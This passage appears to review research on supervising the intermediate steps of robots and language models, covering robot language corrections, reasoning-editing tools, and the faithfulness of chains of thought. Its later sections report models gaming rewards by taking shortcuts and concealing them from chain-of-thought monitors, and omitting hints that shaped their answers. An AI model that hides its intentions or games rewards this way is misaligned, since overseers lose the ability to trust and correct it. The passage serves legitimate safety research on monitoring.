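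In 2022, Stuhlmüller and Byun, of the research organisation Ought, made a more ambitious argument for dividing a long task into short ones that make sense by themselves, then judging each part by whether it does its own job. To find out whether iron supplements would help someone, for example, one part of a system might look for relevant trials and another might assess their quality. If the conclusion is wrong, a person can check each part separately. Training all the parts together on the final result would probably improve that result, but would also change what each part does until nobody could interpret the parts on their own.

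Stuhlmüller and Byun also point out that every neural network is partly trained on outcomes, since training adjusts its inner layers in whatever way improves the final output. By their standard, the smallest understandable parts of a language model trained on step labels are the lines it writes.

Readers of the proposal raised two objections. The first is that developers will be under strong pressure to train the whole system on its results, regardless of the effect on its parts. The second is that a system with clear parts isn't always predictable. A person may find it easier to guess the behaviour of a system trained for one known outcome than that of a hand-written program with thousands of lines.

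### Robots that state their next movement

Several robotics projects have trained policies to produce words before movements, so that a person can correct the words.

*RT-H* (Belkhale, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that first writes a short phrase, such as "move arm forward", then chooses a motor command based on the phrase, the task and the camera image. If the phrase is wrong, a person can replace it and the robot will carry out the new one. The replacements can also serve as training data. The model succeeded in 40% of trials on average, compared with 25% for a similar model that went straight from the instruction to the movement. Training on verbal corrections from 30 episodes per task raised its success rate to 63%. The model without phrases was trained on corrections made by remote control, and its success rate fell from 25% to 13%. Because the two results come from different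 models, the form of the corrections may not explain the whole difference.

A phrase like this is easy to check, because an observer can see whether the arm moves forward, but it doesn't explain why the arm moves. In the cable task, the phrase at step 120 would be something like "close gripper" whether the grip was straight or crooked.

In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a robot model to write out a plan, the current sub-task, the next movement and the positions of the gripper and nearby objects before it moves. This raised its success rate by 28 percentage points on tasks that differed from the training data, without any new robot data, and people could correct the written reasoning in ordinary language. Other models had produced the training text by describing existing demonstrations, so the robot model learned to write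 plausible descriptions. Its success rate doesn't show which parts of those descriptions it relies on.

In *Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024), one policy gives language instructions to a second policy that moves the robot. A person can overrule the first policy by saying, for example, "move a bit to the left". The first policy later trains on these spoken corrections. This improved the robot's performance on long tasks without further remote control.

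These projects mainly measured how often robots succeeded. If a robot does better after someone changes the words, the words influence its movements, and people can use them to fix some failures. Success rates don't show whether reading the words helps people predict what the robot will do or explain why it failed.

### Turning corrections into rules

Most robots that learn from corrections give engineers no readable account of what they learned. An engineer can replay the takeovers that HG-DAgger trained the network to copy, but can't read the network's new weights to find out what the robot learned from them.

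Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIERECOVER*, found a way to turn corrections into rules. An operator takes over the robot, fixes the problem and describes it in a sentence, such as "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate". A vision-language model then writes a short program that calculates

cost = gate × (correction + λ × task)

The gate is 1 when the rule applies and 0 otherwise. The correction term measures how badly the robot is breaking the rule. The task term favours progress, since the robot could otherwise keep a mug upright by never moving it. The weight of the task term is set by λ.

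For the cable, the gate might be 1 when the plug is within 5 cm of the port, and the correction term might be the tilt of the plug in degrees. Suppose the tilt was 6°, 9° and 12° in the steps before the takeover and averaged 2° while the operator had control. The rule passes the software's check because its average score is worse before the takeover (9°) than during it (2°). The lowest score before the takeover, 6°, becomes the threshold. If the plug later approaches the port at 8°, the software predicts the result of several movements that the robot's original policy proposes and picks the one with the lowest predicted score.

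A second check requires the score to exceed the threshold at least once before the takeover. This check can reject very little, because the threshold is the lowest score in that period, so any rule whose score varies while the gate is 1 will pass.

Bahety and colleagues collected five to eight corrections per task in simulation and three to six on a real robot. Their method averaged 61.0% progress on the real tasks, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. In simulation, a version of HG-DAgger that copied the same corrections helped only when the robot started from the situation in which the operator had made the correction, not when the objects had moved or the scene was new. In another test, a single correction about not hitting a coffee machine's steam handle produced a rule that prevented the collision in all ten new scenes.

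Readability may have little to do with these gains. The rules also draw on the operator's description, the vision-language model's general knowledge and, in simulation, exact physics for predicting each movement. Copying corrections uses none of these. Bahety and colleagues also didn't test whether people could predict the robot's behaviour by reading a rule.

The rules make only the correction readable. The original policy, which proposes all or most of the possible movements, remains an ordinary network. A rule is also only as good as the operator's diagnosis. If the operator describes only the jammed plug, the rule won't cover the crooked grip. Because the rules refer to the positions of objects, they can't directly express how hard the plug is pressing on the rim.

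### People who inspect a model's reasoning

Language models already write their reasoning in words, but it is often too long to read. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces HIPPO, a tool that turns a chain of thought into a tree of topics. Users can add, edit, delete or regenerate parts of the tree before the model gives its final response. When they point to a sentence in the response, HIPPO highlights the related parts of the reasoning.

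An early version asked users to confirm every part, and they soon lost patience. The later version stops only where the reasoning depends on something the user hasn't specified. If someone asks where to travel for spring break, for example, the answer depends on what they enjoy.

Sixteen people compared HIPPO with a simpler interface that also let them edit the reasoning. With HIPPO, they reported significantly more control, a better grasp of the reasoning and more awareness of its assumptions. They were also more confident in their final decisions.

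This is decent evidence that a good layout helps people read and change a model's reasoning, but weaker evidence that they understood the model, because the findings rest largely on what participants reported. Their higher confidence could even be misplaced. Pang and colleagues cite earlier research in which the mere presence of an explanation made people trust a system more, sometimes too much. HIPPO is meant for decisions that involve personal trade-offs and often have no right answer, so it is hard to check whether the extra confidence was justified. The study's research questions did not include whether the highlighted reasoning had produced the sentence beside it.

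### Finding the step that failed

The experiments with step labels and edited reasoning give stronger evidence that people and models can find errors in written reasoning and fix some of them.

Models that reason before answering have also become much better at finding errors without special training. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested several of these models on *BIG-Bench Mistake*, a collection of flawed solutions to simple puzzles. The table gives the percentage of solutions in which each model found the first wrong step. Of the three models listed, only GPT-4 does not reason at length before answering.

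| Task | GPT-4 | QwQ-32B | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing brackets in the right order | 17.1 | 66.7 | 88.7 |
| Logical deduction | 40.7 | 66.9 | 82.7 |
| Arithmetic in several steps | 44.0 | 90.3 | 91.0 |
| Tracking objects as they change places | 62.3 | 94.6 | 92.0 |
| Sorting words | 35.0 | 53.2 | 64.3 |

These tests concern errors in a model's written steps. If the model reached its answer in some other way, the first wrong step may be unrelated to the failure, and correcting it would improve the written solution without fixing the model.

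### Changing a step to see if the answer changes

Researchers can look for such cases by altering a step and letting the model continue. If the answer never changes, the step may not have mattered. Von Recum and colleagues tested nine openly available models this way, using 600 mathematics problems that all nine could solve, along with smaller sets of science and logic problems. They cut off each model's reasoning at one of five points and altered it in one of seven ways. Some changes were harmless, such as rewording the reasoning so far. Others added noise, such as a paragraph from Wikipedia, or misled the model with a wrong step, a false fact or the start of an unrelated argument. The model then continued eight times from each altered version.

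In most settings, the models still got the right answer in at least five of the eight continuations for nearly every problem. Early changes reduced accuracy more than late ones, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least often.

The models seem to have read the altered step and rejected it, although this result alone could also mean that they ignored their written reasoning. After an inserted false fact about multiplying by 9, one model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the original equation. Across the models, sentences expressing doubt became more common after most changes and fell back to their usual level within about five sentences.

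The effects of rewording also support this interpretation. Rewording kept the meaning but removed many expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style. They expressed doubt in about 8% of their later sentences, compared with 15% in unaltered reasoning. Rewording also reduced accuracy more consistently than any other change. In another test on logic problems, adding the word "Wait" after an unrelated argument near the start raised the recovery rate by about 20 percentage points. Neither change should have mattered if the written text had no influence on the answer.

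Other experiments found that models follow useful additions to their reasoning as well as rejecting bad ones. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) placed a sentence such as "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas" at the start of a model's reasoning. This raised the share of responses that followed all the instructions by 3 to 7 percentage points in four models. In a harder test, a 32-billion-parameter model had to ignore an irrelevant instruction hidden in the material it was given. It did so 34.8% of the time without an added sentence and 50.2% of the time with one.

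The written steps often influence the answer, but other things may too. Von Recum and colleagues measured robustness rather than faithfulness, and their models were free to redo the work after each change. To learn whether an answer depends on line 2, a researcher would have to change that line and make the model answer without writing more. Even then, the test would not show whether the written reasoning leaves out something else that matters.

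### What models leave out

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' written reasoning leaves out information that influenced their answers. Models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer when the hint was present, the hint had presumably influenced it. In these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was usually longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't a way of saving space.

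They also tested whether outcome supervision makes reasoning more faithful. Rewarding a model for correct answers on hard problems raised the rate of faithful reasoning at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. Outcome rewards alone therefore don't seem to produce faithful reasoning. The study had no group trained on step labels, so it doesn't show whether process supervision would do better.

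Multiple-choice questions may exaggerate the problem. A model can pick a hinted answer without writing anything, in which case its written reasoning only justifies the answer. Emmons and colleagues distinguish this case from tasks in which the model needs the written steps to reach the result. A long calculation is harder to do without writing it down, so the text is more likely to show how the model reached the result. But as models improve, they may need the text less, and people can't label steps that a model doesn't write. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers believe OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) similarly finds that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

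### Rewarding reasoning that looks acceptable

The main objection to training on written reasoning is that a model can earn the reward by changing what it writes without changing its behaviour. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025) that a second language model, reading a reasoning model's chain of thought, could often catch it cheating on programming tasks, and that this could work far better than watching only its actions and outputs. But when they penalised the reasoning for signs of cheating, this did not eliminate the cheating, and the model could learn to hide its intentions.

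Google later saw the same effect. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any released model. The 61% refers to how often the reasoning used terms related to shortcuts. Over the same period, features of the solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26% more common.

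As a rough illustration, suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start of training and mentioned 888 of them in its reasoning. If the total then rose by 26%, to 1,260, it would have mentioned about 801 and left out about 459, roughly four times the original 112. Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen fewer shortcuts, even though the model was taking more.

In a comparable run where the grader had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, though it comes from only one pair of small runs.

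Mistakes like this may be fairly common. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The error affected Anthropic's Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 models and went unnoticed for a long time. Exposure creates the same incentive as in Google's run, but the 8% figure doesn't measure how much the models' reasoning changed.

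Hiding the reasoning from the grader may not fully solve the problem either, because the same network writes the reasoning and the output, and a habit learned in one can carry over to the other. In *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, researchers penalised a model for using the word "detector" in its final output when it solved puzzles about which objects activate a detector. The note reports that penalties on the output alone can make the reasoning less informative. Google's comparison run suggests that the effect isn't always large.

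### Judging a step or penalising an admission

Supporters of process supervision can reply that penalizing a wrong step differs from penalizing a stated intention. Line 2 of the algebra gets a negative label because it is wrong. Deleting the line leaves a gap in the solution, and replacing it with a correct one removes the mistake. By contrast, a programming model penalized for writing "I'll change the test so that it always passes" can avoid the penalty by leaving out the sentence and changing the test anyway.

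Whether the written steps reflect how the model reached its answer matters least when the steps are themselves the product. A mathematical proof is valid if every step follows, however the model found it, so someone who only needs the proof can ignore faithfulness. If a checker such as Lean verifies the proof, nothing the model leaves out can make an invalid proof pass.

Supervising the steps works less well when people read them to find out what a model did and why. Google meant its penalty to discourage taking shortcuts, but a grader that reads the reasoning can catch a shortcut more easily when the model mentions it, so in practice it penalises openness. A judge of individual steps could also penalise openness. Suppose a model guesses that x = 6 and writes, "The answer is probably a small whole number, so I'll try 6." A strict judge might mark this as poor reasoning. If the model makes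 the same guess silently and then writes four tidy lines of algebra, every line gets a positive label. Training on these labels would reward the second solution, even though it is less faithful to how the model found the answer.

Labellers could reduce this problem by accepting a guess that the model states openly and then checks. DeepSeek's proof-writing model similarly earns some reward for correctly reporting that its own proof is wrong. However, that reward covers faults in the finished proof and doesn't require the model to report how it found the proof.

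A robot's stated next movement is easier to check than a language model's written reasoning, at least for simple phrases, because people can watch the robot move but can't watch the model's unwritten reasoning. If a robot writes "move arm left" and its arm moves right, the operator can see the mismatch and correct it without relying on the robot's account. The operator can then give feedback on the phrase based on what the arm did.

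No published experiment seems to have tested whether judging if each step is valid is safer than penalising steps that admit to a shortcut. Google compared visible reasoning with hidden reasoning under a penalty for shortcuts, but did not compare these two ways of judging steps. A direct test would train copies of one model on programming tasks in which software can detect every shortcut from the files alone. One copy would get labels for whether each step was sound, with no penalty for openly describing a shortcut. Another would be penalised for any step that mentioned a shortcut, and a third would be graded only on its finished work. Researchers could then compare how often each copy took shortcuts and how often its reasoning mentioned them.
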